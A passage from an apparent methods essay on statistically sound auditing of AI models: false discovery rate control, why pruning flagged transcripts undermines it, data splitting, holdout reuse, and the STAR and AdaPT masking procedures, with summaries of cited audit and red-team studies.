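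Hiding the labels isn't always enough. Bourgon and colleagues describe an analyst who ignores the true groups, lets a program sort the samples into two clusters, and keeps the genes that differ most between the clusters. If the real groups differ strongly, the clusters will match them, and the analyst has still filtered by the test result. An auditor who conceals the names of two models but sorts the transcripts by writing style could make the same mistake.

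A topic is side information if auditors decide which topics to drop before they see any results. If they look up which topics have the smallest p-values and then drop the rest, they are pruning by p-value. *AdaPT* (Lei and Fithian, 2016) reduces the problem to the question "what did the analyst know and when did she know it?"

### Why the top of a valid list has no guarantee of its own

Auditors can also correct first and prune afterward. They apply the procedure to all 4,000 flags, get a valid list of about 350, and pick the ten most alarming for a report to management. But the 10% limit applies to the average share of false alarms on the whole list. About 32 of the 350 flags are false alarms, and all ten chosen flags could be among them without violating the limit.

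Whether the correction still holds depends on how the auditors choose which flags to keep. Ebrahimpoor and Goeman (2021), in *Inflated false discovery rate due to volcano plots*, explain that picking the results with the smallest p-values is generally safe, but picking those with the largest apparent effects, as geneticists routinely do, is riskier. In simulations with 20,000 genes and a 5% target, the reported gene with the largest estimated effect was a false alarm up to 77% of the time under the least favourable settings. The researchers also compared blood samples from six children with a *Shigella* infection and six healthy children, then checked the results against the remaining samples in the dataset. In one such run, 17% of the 420 genes chosen for their large effects failed the check, compared with an expected 4.5%.

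Large apparent effects often come from noisy measurements. Suppose an audit tolerates a failure rate of 10%, and 1,000 of its null flags are scenarios that fail at exactly that rate and that the auditors ran only four times each. About four of these scenarios will fail at least three of their four runs by luck. Each will then have a p-value of at most 0.0037, which passes a threshold of 0.0088, and an observed failure rate of at least 75%. A real flag with a true rate of 30% will practically never show a rate that high in 100 runs. If all the real flags are of this kind and the auditors sort the list by observed failure rate, highest first, these false alarms will be at the top.

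Removing redundant findings can raise the share that are false. An audit might report both "the model deceives customers" and the narrower "the model deceives customers about refunds", and an editor might keep only the narrower claim to avoid repetition. Katsevich, Sabatti and Bogomolov (2018), in *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control*, give a small example of this kind in which the share of false findings rises from one in six to one in three. A narrower claim can be false when the broad one is true, but not the other way round, so an editor who keeps the narrower claims tends to keep the false ones.

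Katsevich and colleagues propose a correction, Focused BH, for auditors who can write down their filter in advance. It still estimates the number of null flags as n × t, using all n flags, but divides by the number that survive the filter. If a filter always removes half of the flags that pass, the threshold has to fall to about 0.004. If 75% of the real flags have p-values below that, about 314 flags pass and 157 survive. About 14 of the 314 are null, so even if the filter kept all of them, they would make up 9% of the final list. The researchers prove that Focused BH controls the FDR under certain conditions, such as when the p-values are independent and the filter is a fixed rule that depends only on which flags passed.

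An auditor's judgment is not a rule of that kind. A good auditor may well remove false alarms more often than real failures, which would make the list better than the guarantee requires, but no theorem about p-values can prove that a particular auditor does so. A list that controls the family-wise error rate is safer to prune, because removing flags from a list with no false alarms cannot introduce one. Statisticians have also developed bounds on the number of false alarms that hold for every possible subset of the list at once.

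### What the false discovery rate leaves unbounded

Even without pruning, the FDR is only an average of the false share across audits. Benjamini and Hochberg explain that no procedure can guarantee the false share in every audit, because if all the flags are null, reporting even one makes the share 100%. In a long list of independent flags, the false share mostly stays close to that average. In the example with 350 reported flags, it would usually fall between about 6% and 12%.

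When flags tend to be wrong together, the number of false discoveries in a single audit is much harder to predict. Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, shuffled the labels in real genetic datasets so that any finding would be false, then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a 5% target. It reported nothing in more than 95% of the datasets, as the theory requires. In some of the others, it reported as many as a fifth of all the features tested, which can mean thousands of false findings. A long shortlist is therefore poor evidence that any of its flags are real. If one quirk of a judge model inflates the scores of a whole family of transcripts, hundreds of false flags can appear together.

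The FDR also doesn't count missed failures, which in the running example include 80 of the 400 real flags and any failures that no scanner flagged. An empty list is therefore weaker evidence about the model when the search was less thorough.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. If n independent prompts produce no harmful output, the harm rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence. For 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench benchmark, that limit is 0.57%, or about one in 174. The chance that an unsafe model passes without a single harmful output depends on how rare the harm is:

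| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. To have less than a 5% chance of missing a harm entirely, a suite needs 299 prompts if the harm occurs once in 100 prompts, 2,995 if it occurs once in 1,000, and almost 30,000 if it occurs once in 10,000.

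Kaur rejects the conclusion that clean results are worthless, and the numbers support this for common harms. With 520 prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as likely if the true rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, which is substantial evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. Testers who adapt their attacks can do better than a fixed list of prompts. If a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign is nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. Those percentages are illustrative, and testers would need to measure them on models already known to be safe or unsafe. A campaign counts as one trial, however many messages it contains, because each message depends on the replies before it.

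The 0.57% figure applies only to prompts like those in the test and to harms that the judge recognises. If the judge catches half of the harms, the limit on the true rate is about 1.1%. Benchmark prompts are also often variations on a few templates, so they give less information than the same number of independent prompts. By Kaur's rough correction, 520 prompts in groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, give about as much information as 153 independent ones.

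Auditors can't apply the formula to a list they have pruned until it is empty. The formula requires that no harmful output occurred, but auditors can drop a flag because its p-value was 0.02 or because they found it unpersuasive. To put a limit on the harm rate, they have to count the confirmed harms in the full set of runs.

The FDR also does not account for severity. Suppose 200 of the 4,000 flags are for deception and all 200 are null. At the shared threshold of 0.0088, there is an 83% chance that at least one reaches the shortlist, where every deception flag would be false. Auditors can reduce this risk by treating deception as a separate list with its own 10% target, provided they define the category before seeing the results. If the flags are independent, the chance of reporting any of the 200 then falls to at most 10%. However, the separate list has a stricter threshold. If five of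 the deception flags were real, the procedure would be certain to report all five only if each had a p-value of 0.0025 or less, so auditors would probably need to run those scenarios more times than the rest.

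## Choosing on one part of the data and confirming on another

Auditors can prune flags however they like if they then test the surviving flags on data they didn't use for pruning. Statisticians call this data splitting, and Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, trace it to at least 1975. The auditors divide their evidence into an exploratory part and a held-out part. They may use the exploratory part in any way, including to read transcripts, rewrite scanners, follow hunches, or drop a topic because its results look dull. They then write down a shortlist, compute a p-value for each flag on it from the held-out data alone, and correct for the number of flags on the shortlist.

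### Why the split works

Given the exploratory data, the shortlist is fixed, because the auditors built it from those data alone. If the held-out data are independent of the exploratory data, they behave as they would if the shortlist had been chosen before the audit began. Every null flag on the shortlist therefore has a valid held-out p-value, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure applies as usual. This is true for each possible set of exploratory data, so it is also true on average.

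The argument holds no matter how the auditors made their choices. Neufeld and colleagues point out that the exploration can be improvised and unrecorded, whereas methods that use all the data for both purposes need a formal description of the selection rule. An auditor who has picked out thirty suspicious patterns therefore corrects for thirty tests on the held-out data and needs no record of the patterns passed over. According to *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* (2022), the shortlist can even come from an infinite pool of ideas.

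Good pruning also increases the number of real failures that auditors find. Suppose the 4,000 flags are scenarios. The model deceives the user in 30% of runs in the 400 real ones and in 10%, the tolerated rate, in the 3,600 null ones. If auditors run every scenario 20 times and apply the correction with a 10% target, they report about 165 flags, of which about 157 are real. If they first prune the list to 500 by reading old transcripts, mistakenly dropping 100 real flags, and then run only those 500 scenarios 20 times each, they report about 237 flags, of which about 228 are real. They find about 70 more real failures with an eighth as many new runs. With worse pruning they would find fewer, but the FDR would still be at most 10%.

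Auditors of AI models can often generate new data for confirmation after exploring, and only for the flags they kept, whereas geneticists usually have to set data aside before they explore.

### What has to stay separate

The two parts must be independent with respect to the claim the auditors want to make. New runs of the same scenario are enough to test a flag about that scenario, but testing a flag about a kind of situation, such as "the model lies about refunds when customers are angry", requires new prompts. Suppose the auditors have ten responses to each of 30 prompts and put five from each prompt in each part. One odd prompt that nearly always provokes a lie can then lead the auditors to the claim and also help confirm it.

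*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by keeping all the responses to a prompt on the same side of the split. Auditors should do the same with near-copies, such as prompts written from the same template, or conversations that different probing agents started from the same seed.

Auditors cannot split the data behind a flag about a single transcript. Neufeld and colleagues give the similar example of many candidates with one measurement each. If an analyst picks the best candidate from half of them, the other half contains no information about it. Auditors can still split the flag's p-value by looking at one part of it and keeping the rest hidden.

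### An audit of how two models differ

Pope and colleagues look for unexpected differences between a model and a modified version of it. They group related prompts and collect responses from both models. For each group, GPT-5 reads about 20 responses from each model and writes a short hypothesis about how they differ. Qwen3-Next then receives the hypothesis and one held-out prompt with its response. Without being told which model wrote the response, it scores how well the response fits the description of the original model, from 0 to 100. It scores 80 to 400 held-out responses per hypothesis.

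If the hypothesis is useless, the two models' scores should be randomly mixed. A Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one group of scores tends to rank above another, gives the p-value. The researchers then apply Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% to all the hypotheses from one collection of prompts. They also report the AUC, which here is the probability that a random response from the original model scores higher than a random response from the modified one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

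They first tried the method on differences they had planted. To make the modified model, they instructed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to answer like a person with one of 36 traits or beliefs, such as narcissism or an interest in music. For each persona they tested hypotheses from 35 groups of prompts about the other personas, and they repeated the exercise four times. On average, 34.6 of the 35 hypotheses passed. Their mean AUC was 0.94 on held-out prompts from the same group and 0.88 on prompts from other groups. A judge model then decided whether each hypothesis described the planted persona. Every run had at least one that did, and on average 65% of the groups produced a matching hypothesis. The share ranged from 88% for a desire to influence the world to 10% for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which the model rarely expressed even when instructed to.

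So about a third of the hypotheses passed without identifying the persona. The models did differ, and these descriptions helped Qwen tell them apart, with a mean AUC of 0.90, so they weren't statistical false alarms. Pope and colleagues report that the descriptions typically covered related but less specific traits. The test's null hypothesis is that the description doesn't help distinguish the models. A description can therefore pass even if part of it is wrong, so auditors who need all of it to be true have to test each clause.

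The planted personas show that the method can find large differences. They reveal little about false alarms, because almost nothing in the experiment was null. Three real modifications are more informative:

- **Reasoning distillation:** Llama 3.1 8B against a version trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1.
- **Knowledge editing:** Llama 3 8B against a version in which the researchers had rewritten ten facts.
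- **Unlearning:** Llama 2 7B against a version trained to forget Harry Potter.

The table gives the average number of hypotheses that passed over three runs.

| Modification | Statements about personality and values (135 tested) | Sentences to complete (50 tested) | Questions that invite common misconceptions (15 tested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
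| Unlearning | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The edited model often drifted into talking about Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. One of its ten new facts was that a man was living in Tirana, the Albanian capital, when he died. A conventional test, which measures how likely a model is to answer "yes" or "no" to the statements about personality, had shown almost no change. The model trained to forget Harry Potter left more sentences unfinished and made more factual errors, although none of the hypotheses from those sentences mentioned Harry Potter. That effect was slight, with a mean AUC of 0.59.

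The absence of confirmed differences for unlearning is encouraging, because a method prone to false positives would probably have reported some among 135 attempts. But nobody knows whether all 135 hypotheses were null. The researchers calculate that, with 400 judgments, a single real difference among 135 hypotheses needs an AUC of about 0.60 to pass, so the test could have missed weaker ones.

The choice of scoring model affects how much the audit finds. Replacing Qwen with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reduced the average number of passing hypotheses for knowledge editing from 29.3 to 14.0. Because the scoring is blind, a poor scorer should mostly miss real differences rather than create false ones.

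The 5% guarantee comes from a theorem about Benjamini–Hochberg whose conditions this audit doesn't fully meet. The 817 misconception questions make 15 groups of about 54, so when Qwen makes hundreds of judgments per group, many concern the same question and aren't independent. The system also gives GPT-5 a summary of hypotheses that have passed a provisional test, so that it proposes different ones. Each group has its own held-out prompts, so this shouldn't invalidate any single p-value, but the theorem assumes that the list of hypotheses doesn't depend on earlier results. A later step condenses the passing hypotheses into themes, and the researchers don't test those themes. Even so, this is a much stronger check than reading transcripts and reporting an impression, and it costs about nine cents per hypothesis in model fees, not counting the responses themselves.

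### An audit of where a model's errors concentrate

In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh combine their search for error patterns with a held-out check and call the procedure JANUS. It starts with a fixed list of yes/no properties of the test questions, such as whether a question is long. For each property, it compares the model's error rate on questions that have the property with the rate on those that don't. The decoys are properties whose yes/no labels a computer has shuffled among the questions. JANUS estimates the share of chance findings at each cut-off as

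estimated false share = number of properties × share of decoys that pass / number of properties that pass

and uses the lowest cut-off at which this is 10% or less. With 10 properties and 200 decoys, six properties can pass together only if no more than 12 decoys do, since 10 × 12 / 200 = 0.6, which is a tenth of six. JANUS then confirms a property if the held-out questions show a difference in the same direction of at least 10 percentage points.

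Unlike in ordinary data splitting, auditors must settle the list of properties before looking at the errors in either part. If they want to get ideas for properties from errors, they need a third set of questions.

The researchers audited Claude Haiku 4.5 three times. For the first audit, they wrote 160 questions that required the model to find a code in linked tables, and it got 58 wrong. JANUS confirmed six of ten properties. Five involved long chains of lookups, a difficulty the researchers had built in. The error rate was 65% when getting from a project to its code took three lookups and 7.5% when it took one. The sixth was a lower error rate when the relevant rows came late in the tables. The gap for long chains was 67 percentage points in the exploratory half of the data and 48 in the held-out half. Gaps often shrink like this when people select a pattern because it looks large.

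The other audits used public benchmarks. JANUS tested 7 properties on 150 questions from MuSiQue and 41 properties on 115 questions from LongBench v2, and none passed the decoy stage. In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, with a different split and cut-off, the held-out check rejected a pattern involving named entities. The error rate in the exploratory half was 36 points lower on questions with a high density of named entities, with an uncorrected p-value of 0.008, but the difference was only 5 points in the held-out half.

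Decoys had no advantage over standard methods. Permutation tests followed by Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% selected the same six properties as the decoys in the first audit and none in the other audits. At 5% they selected two.

The researchers also shuffled the model's errors 50,000 times, so that any pattern found would be false, and compared how often each method reported at least one.

| Audit | JANUS, decoy stage | JANUS, after the held-out check | Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% | Benjamini–Hochberg, after the same check |
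|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 11.0% | 3.3% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| MuSiQue | 9.9% | 2.6% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 23.0% | 8.5% | 4.6% | 1.4% |

Because there was nothing real to find, these percentages are FDRs. The decoy stage therefore exceeded its nominal 10% slightly in the first audit and badly on LongBench v2, where it compared 41 properties with only 100 decoys. Benjamini–Hochberg stayed below 10% each time.

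The held-out check brought every figure below 10%, but those figures come from three datasets with no real patterns in them. *Measurement Under Selection* claims no FDR guarantee for JANUS and says the held-out check isn't a significance test. A fixed minimum of 10 points is easy to pass by luck in a small sample. If half of 60 held-out questions have an irrelevant property and the model gets half of the 60 wrong, the property has more than a one-in-five chance of showing a gap that large in the expected direction. Auditors who want a guarantee should compute p-values from the held-out data and correct those, as Pope and colleagues do.

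### The price in missed failures

Splitting the runs leaves auditors with fewer to explore and fewer for the final test. Suppose they have 20 runs of each scenario and can't collect more. If they test on all 20, about 305 of the 400 real flags reach a p-value of 0.05. If they explore ten of the runs and test on the other ten, only about 140 do, even before any correction for the length of the list.

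JANUS lost much of its ability to detect real patterns this way. In simulated audits of the same sizes, each with one real pattern, JANUS confirmed the pattern less than 10% of the time when the true difference in error rates was 15 points. The difference had to be about 36 to 37 points for JANUS to confirm the pattern in 80% of simulations with the sample sizes of the first two audits, and 46 to 47 points with that of LongBench v2. The empty results on the public benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that the model's errors have no pattern.

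Splitting accounts for only part of this, because the samples were small to begin with. A single test on all 150 MuSiQue questions, with no split and no correction, would still need a difference of about 22 points to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Pope and colleagues, who could generate more responses, estimate that detecting a difference with an AUC of 0.62 at 80% power takes about 144 held-out judgments if it is the only hypothesis, and about 412 if it is the only real difference among 135 hypotheses.

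Data splitting also wastes some chances to test flags. *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* proves that, for the family-wise error rate, another procedure can always do at least as well and sometimes better. If every flag on the shortlist passes, ordinary data splitting stops, although the auditors could test another batch at no extra risk. They can instead use the exploratory data to write a reserve list in advance, and test it only if the whole shortlist passes. The paper conjectures, but doesn't prove, that a better procedure also exists for the FDR.

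Data carving, a more elaborate method, recovers some of the information that pruning left unused in the exploratory data. It requires a mathematical description of how the auditors pruned, and nobody can write one for human judgment. When auditors prune by judgment, a plain split is usually the better choice, particularly if new runs are cheap.

### Going back to the held-out data

The guarantee covers only one use of the held-out data. Suppose auditors test a shortlist of 20 flags on those data and 12 are not confirmed. They examine the 12, narrow the wording of some, adjust a scanner and test again on the same data. The held-out data have become exploratory because the new claims depend on chance features of them, so the p-values from the second test are not valid.

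Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show that held-out data can give a misleading result on only its second use. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random measurements and a label chosen by coin flip, so no method could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. They split the examples into an exploratory half and a held-out half, and kept only the measurements that seemed related to the label, in the same direction, in both. They then combined the 500 that looked strongest in the exploratory half into a single predictor. Its accuracy was over 63% on the held-out half, which had been used only once before, to check the individual measurements.

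Trying several splits is another form of reuse. *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression* (2018) calls it unrealistic to expect analysts to settle for one random split, and warns that choosing which split to report invalidates the result. When the JANUS researchers split the same data in 200 different ways, they confirmed a pattern in 3 of the splits for MuSiQue and 6 for LongBench v2. An auditor who kept trying new splits would eventually have found a pattern that passed. Auditors can prevent this by recording the split before they explore the data.

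Dwork and colleagues also propose a way to reuse held-out data safely, called Thresholdout. A program, or custodian, keeps the held-out data and answers questions about averages, such as the share of runs in which the model shows some behaviour. For each question it does the following:

1. It computes the average in both the exploratory and the held-out data.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, plus some random noise, it returns the exploratory average. The auditors learn only that the two roughly agree.
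3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out average with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The noise hides the influence of any single held-out example, so auditors can't gradually fit their claims to those examples. When the researchers repeated their experiment with Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true 50%. In a version with 20 measurements weakly related to the label, the method still found a useful predictor.

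That success was observed rather than guaranteed, because the experiment used less noise than the theorem requires. The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, all the answers will be accurate if the held-out set is large enough. The number of questions can be enormous as long as few of them count against the budget. But by the theorem's formula, to guarantee 1,000 answers to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence and a budget of ten, the custodian would need about 17 million held-out examples. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) derives another bound, but with a threshold of 4 points and 95% confidence, it can't guarantee an error below about 18 points, however large the held-out set.

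Thresholdout also protects averages rather than p-values, which a small change in the data can alter greatly. *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) gives a correction for p-values that depends on how much the auditors have learned about the held-out data. In the simplest case, the auditors have received k yes/no answers and must divide their p-value threshold by 2^k. Ten answers have 1,024 possible sequences, and each could have led to a different final claim. If each claim would pass by luck with probability t, the chance that the auditors end up with one that does is at most 1,024 × t. A threshold of 0.05 therefore becomes about 0.00005, and an FDR target must be divided by the same factor.

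The penalty grows more slowly if most answers are the same. Dwork and colleagues describe a version in which the custodian confirms or rejects each claim and stops after a set number of rejections. With 100 answers and at most two rejections, there are 5,051 possible sequences of answers instead of 2^100, so the threshold falls to about 0.00001.

For most scenarios, auditors would do better to run the model again than to accept such penalties. Rationing makes more sense for evidence they can't easily replace, such as records of real use or hand-labelled transcripts. A team that compares its scanner with the same 500 labelled transcripts after every revision is reusing held-out data, and its final accuracy figure will probably be too high. It should keep some of those labels unseen until the scanner is finished.

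## Pruning while part of the evidence stays hidden

When auditors can't split the data behind a flag, or can't collect new runs, they can split the flag's p-value instead. They see one part while they prune, and a custodian with the full p-values uses the hidden part to estimate how many of the remaining flags are false.

Lei and Fithian introduced this idea in AdaPT, and in *STAR*, Lei, Ramdas and Fithian (2017) built a version for pruning a list. Both papers prove that the false discovery rate stays within the target however the auditors choose which flags to strike, provided that the p-values of null flags are independent and no more likely to be small than large.

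### How STAR works

Suppose a flag has a p-value of 0.003. The custodian shows the auditor only min(p, 1 − p), the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is 0.003. A flag with a p-value of 0.997 gets the same masked value. The auditor therefore knows that the p-value is either 0.003 or 0.997, but not which. Pruning then goes as follows:

1. The custodian shows the masked value of every flag, along with side information such as its topic.
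2. The custodian reports an estimate of the share of remaining flags that are false: (2 + 2 × number of remaining flags with p above 0.5) / (1 + number of remaining flags).
3. If the estimate is at most the target α, pruning stops and the auditor reports every remaining flag.
4. Otherwise the auditor strikes one or more flags, for any reason, and can't bring them back.
5. The custodian reveals the full p-values of the struck flags and returns to step 2.

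If the p-values of null flags are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then 0.003 and 0.997 are equally likely, and the masked value doesn't reveal which one a flag has. However the auditor chooses, about half of the null flags left on the list should have p-values above 0.5. Real flags rarely do, so doubling the number of flags above 0.5 gives a rough count of the null flags. An auditor who favors null flags with tiny masked values will keep about as many with p-values near 0.997 as near 0.003, and the estimated number of null flags will be high.

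The added 2 and 1 protect against reporting false alarms by chance. Suppose every flag is null and the auditor removes them one by one. Half the time, the last flag left has a p-value below 0.5. Without the added numbers, the estimate for that one flag would be zero, and the auditor would report a false alarm. Adding the 2 and 1 raises the estimate to 2 / 2, or 100%.

The auditor can follow a hunch, fit a statistical model, ask a language model or switch between these halfway through, without recording why. Poor judgment leads to a short or empty list but doesn't raise the false discovery rate above the target. This holds only if the auditor doesn't learn the hidden half from anything else, and a raw transcript could easily reveal it.

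### A pruning run on 4,000 flags

In the running example, 400 of the 4,000 flags are real and 3,600 are null. Suppose the auditor has no side information and strikes the flags with the largest masked values. The table uses the same p-values as before (for instance, 80% of the real flags have p-values below 0.009) and assumes no real flag has a p-value above 0.5.

| Largest masked value kept | Real flags left | Null flags left | Null flags with p above 0.5 | STAR's estimate |
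|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the full list) | 400 | 3,600 | 1,800 | 0.90 |
| 0.053 | 340 | 382 | 191 | 0.53 |
| 0.027 | 332 | 194 | 97 | 0.37 |
| 0.009 | 320 | 65 | 32 | 0.17 |
| 0.004 | 300 | 29 | 14 | 0.09 |

With a 10% target, pruning stops at about the last row. The auditor reports 329 flags, of which 29 (9%) are null. The custodian's estimate at that row is (2 + 2 × 14) / (1 + 329), or 0.09. The auditor sees only the masked values, the total number of flags left, the estimate and the p-values of struck flags, and never sees the middle three columns.

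This result is slightly worse than that of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which reported 320 real flags from the same list. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that STAR does worse than a refined version of Benjamini–Hochberg when the auditor knows only the flags' p-values. One reason is that STAR reports the whole remaining list, including the 14 null flags with p-values above 0.996.

The auditor can do better by using side information. Suppose half of the 4,000 flags come from role-play scenarios and are all null, and the other half, from customer-service scenarios, include all 400 real flags. The auditor doesn't know this, and prunes to a masked value of 0.009 as before. By then the custodian has revealed thousands of p-values. Among the struck flags with masked values between 0.009 and 0.053, about 88 role-play flags have p-values below 0.5 and about 88 have p-values above it, compared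 with about 90 and 70 for customer service.

The auditor can also learn from the masked values. About 349 customer-service flags remain but only 36 role-play flags, the number chance alone would leave from 2,000 null flags. The auditor concludes that the role-play scenarios are probably harmless and strikes all 36. That leaves 320 real flags and 29 null ones, and the estimate drops from 0.17 to 0.09. Pruning stops with 20 more real flags than before and no additional false alarms.

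Under STAR, the auditor can drop a topic based on its p-values because masking hides which side of 0.5 the remaining p-values lie on. Without masking, doing so would invalidate an ordinary correction on the remaining flags.

In an AI audit, side information could include the seed instruction, the scanner that raised the flag, and how often an earlier model failed in the same scenario. If a flag means that the new model is worse than the earlier one, the earlier model's results would be unsuitable because the p-value would depend on them.

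### Choosing the shape of the list

Lei and colleagues designed STAR for lists that must satisfy a condition the auditor sets at the start. Pruning continues until the estimate is at most α and the list meets the condition. For example, auditors who have time to investigate only 100 flags could require a list of 100 or fewer. They could also require that the list never contain a narrow claim, such as "the model deceives customers about refunds", without the broader claim that the model deceives customers. Auditors can safely remove redundant claims during pruning, but removing them after the list is finished is risky.

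Claims of this kind form a tree, with the broadest at the root. In simulated trees of 1,000 hypotheses, 50 of them real, STAR worked well wherever the real ones were. Methods that start at the root and work downward sometimes found almost nothing because they stopped at a weak result near the top. However, one of them beat STAR when the strongest evidence was near the root. The theorem doesn't apply if auditors calculate the p-value for a broad claim from the p-values of the narrower ones, because the p-values would then be dependent. Auditors would need separate runs for each claim.

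Another experiment arranged 2,500 hypotheses in a square grid and made only those inside a single region real. STAR had to report a region without dents or holes, but it still found more of the real hypotheses than Benjamini–Hochberg or AdaPT, which had no such restriction. A program acting as the auditor used the masked values to estimate how strong the evidence was at each point, then repeatedly removed a strip from the edge where the evidence looked weakest. Its first estimates, made before the custodian had revealed anything, had a correlation above 0.98 with estimates from the full p-values, so masking had hidden very little that was useful for choosing what to remove.

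The researchers also searched 9,409 questionnaires from shopping-mall customers for a group with unusually high incomes. Each customer's p-value came from the rank of their income, and the program trimmed the range of one demographic variable at a time. At all three targets, it most often selected the same group, which included homeowners who lived in houses and had spent more than ten years in the area. Auditors could search test scenarios the same way, using features such as conversation length or the number of available tools, to find a kind of situation in which a model often fails.

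### Other ways to divide a p-value

The mask min(p, 1 − p) is one case of a general method. The custodian keeps a function h(p) for estimating false alarms, and the auditor sees a function g(p). The estimate is

(h(1) + sum of h(p) over the remaining flags) / (1 + number of remaining flags)

The function h must never fall as p rises, and h(p) must average 1 when p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that each null flag adds about 1 to the sum on average. That average must still be 1 for every value of g(p), so that seeing g(p) doesn't help anyone predict h(p) for a null flag. In the standard version, h(p) is 2 when p is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

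Lei and colleagues derive g from h using H(p), the integral of h(x) − 1 from 0 to p. H falls from zero and then rises back to zero, so it takes nearly every value twice, once at a small p-value and once at a large one. The custodian gives both p-values the same masked value, the smaller of the two. In the standard version, H(p) is −p up to 0.5 and p − 1 after that, so the method pairs p with 1 − p.

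The dividing line can be moved from 0.5. If it is 0.8, h(p) is 5 above the line and 0 below it, and a p-value of 0.02 shares its masked value with 0.995. The final list then contains one large null p-value for every four small ones, instead of equal numbers. But the estimate starts with h(1), which is now 5, so at a 10% target the list needs at least 49 flags. The researchers recommend 0.5. In their simulations, the choice of line made little difference, and smoother versions of h found fewer real effects.

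### AdaPT and the flags it leaves out

AdaPT uses the same mask but reports only the remaining flags with p-values below 0.5. Let R be the number of those, and A the number of remaining flags with p-values above 0.5. The estimate is

(1 + A) / R

A stands in for the number of null flags among the R, since null flags fall on both sides equally often.

When the auditor in the running example has pruned to a masked value of 0.053, A is 191 and R is 531, so the estimate is 0.36. The same list passed a 10% correction earlier, after an auditor had discarded the 3,000 weakest flags. Under AdaPT, the auditor would have kept pruning. At a masked value of 0.009, A is 32 and R is 352, so the estimate is 0.094. Pruning stops there, leaving 320 real flags and 32 null ones, about the same list as Benjamini–Hochberg produces.

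In the same notation, STAR's estimate is 2(1 + A) / (1 + A + R), which is at most α exactly when (1 + A) / R is at most α / (2 − α). STAR with a 10% target therefore stops at the same point as AdaPT with a 5.3% target. If auditors finish this STAR run and then drop every flag with a p-value above 0.5, AdaPT's theorem applies to the remaining flags and limits their false discovery rate to 5.3%. In the running example, this removes 14 null flags from the 329 and leaves 15 null flags among the remaining 315.

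AdaPT is therefore the better choice for auditors who don't need the list to have a particular shape. STAR's advantage is that auditors know before stopping exactly which flags the report will contain. Under AdaPT, some of the remaining flags will drop out when the custodian reveals their p-values, and nobody can predict whether a broad claim will drop out while a narrower one stays.

In AdaPT's original form, the auditor lowers a p-value threshold instead of striking flags by hand. The threshold can differ between kinds of flag, such as 0.02 for customer-service scenarios and 0.001 for role-play. Lei and Fithian's proof also covers an auditor who strikes individual flags.

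Side information helped greatly in one of their tests, which looked for genes that respond to a low dose of estrogen in breast cancer cells. The data covered 22,283 genes with only five trials at each dose, and Benjamini–Hochberg had detected none in earlier work. Lei and Fithian ordered the genes by how strongly they seemed to respond to higher doses and gave AdaPT this order as side information. AdaPT made more discoveries than any of the twelve methods they compared it with. Most of these discoveries disappeared when they shuffled the order, so the gain came from the side information rather than from overfitting. On a dataset of yeast proteins, AdaPT did no better than simpler methods.

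Auditors who don't want to choose a target can keep pruning until the list is empty and calculate a q-value for each flag that AdaPT could report. A flag's q-value is the lowest estimate that the custodian gave before the auditors struck it, and so the lowest target at which AdaPT would have reported it. The theorem covers only a target that the auditors fixed in advance, not one that they chose because they liked the resulting list.

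### Short lists and favourite flags

Neither method can report a very short list. Even when no remaining flag has a p-value above 0.5, STAR's estimate is 2 / (1 + number of flags), which is above 10% for any list of fewer than 19 flags. AdaPT's estimate is then 1 / (number of reported flags), which is above 10% for fewer than 10 reported flags. Each remaining flag with a p-value above 0.5 raises the minimum by 20 flags for STAR and by 10 reported flags for AdaPT.

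This could be a serious problem for a small audit. Suppose an audit has eight real failures, all with p-values of practically zero. Benjamini–Hochberg would report them. AdaPT can report them only if the auditor also keeps at least two other flags with p-values below 0.5 and strikes every flag with a p-value above 0.5. If the other flags are all null and the auditor keeps two, AdaPT can report the failures one time in four.

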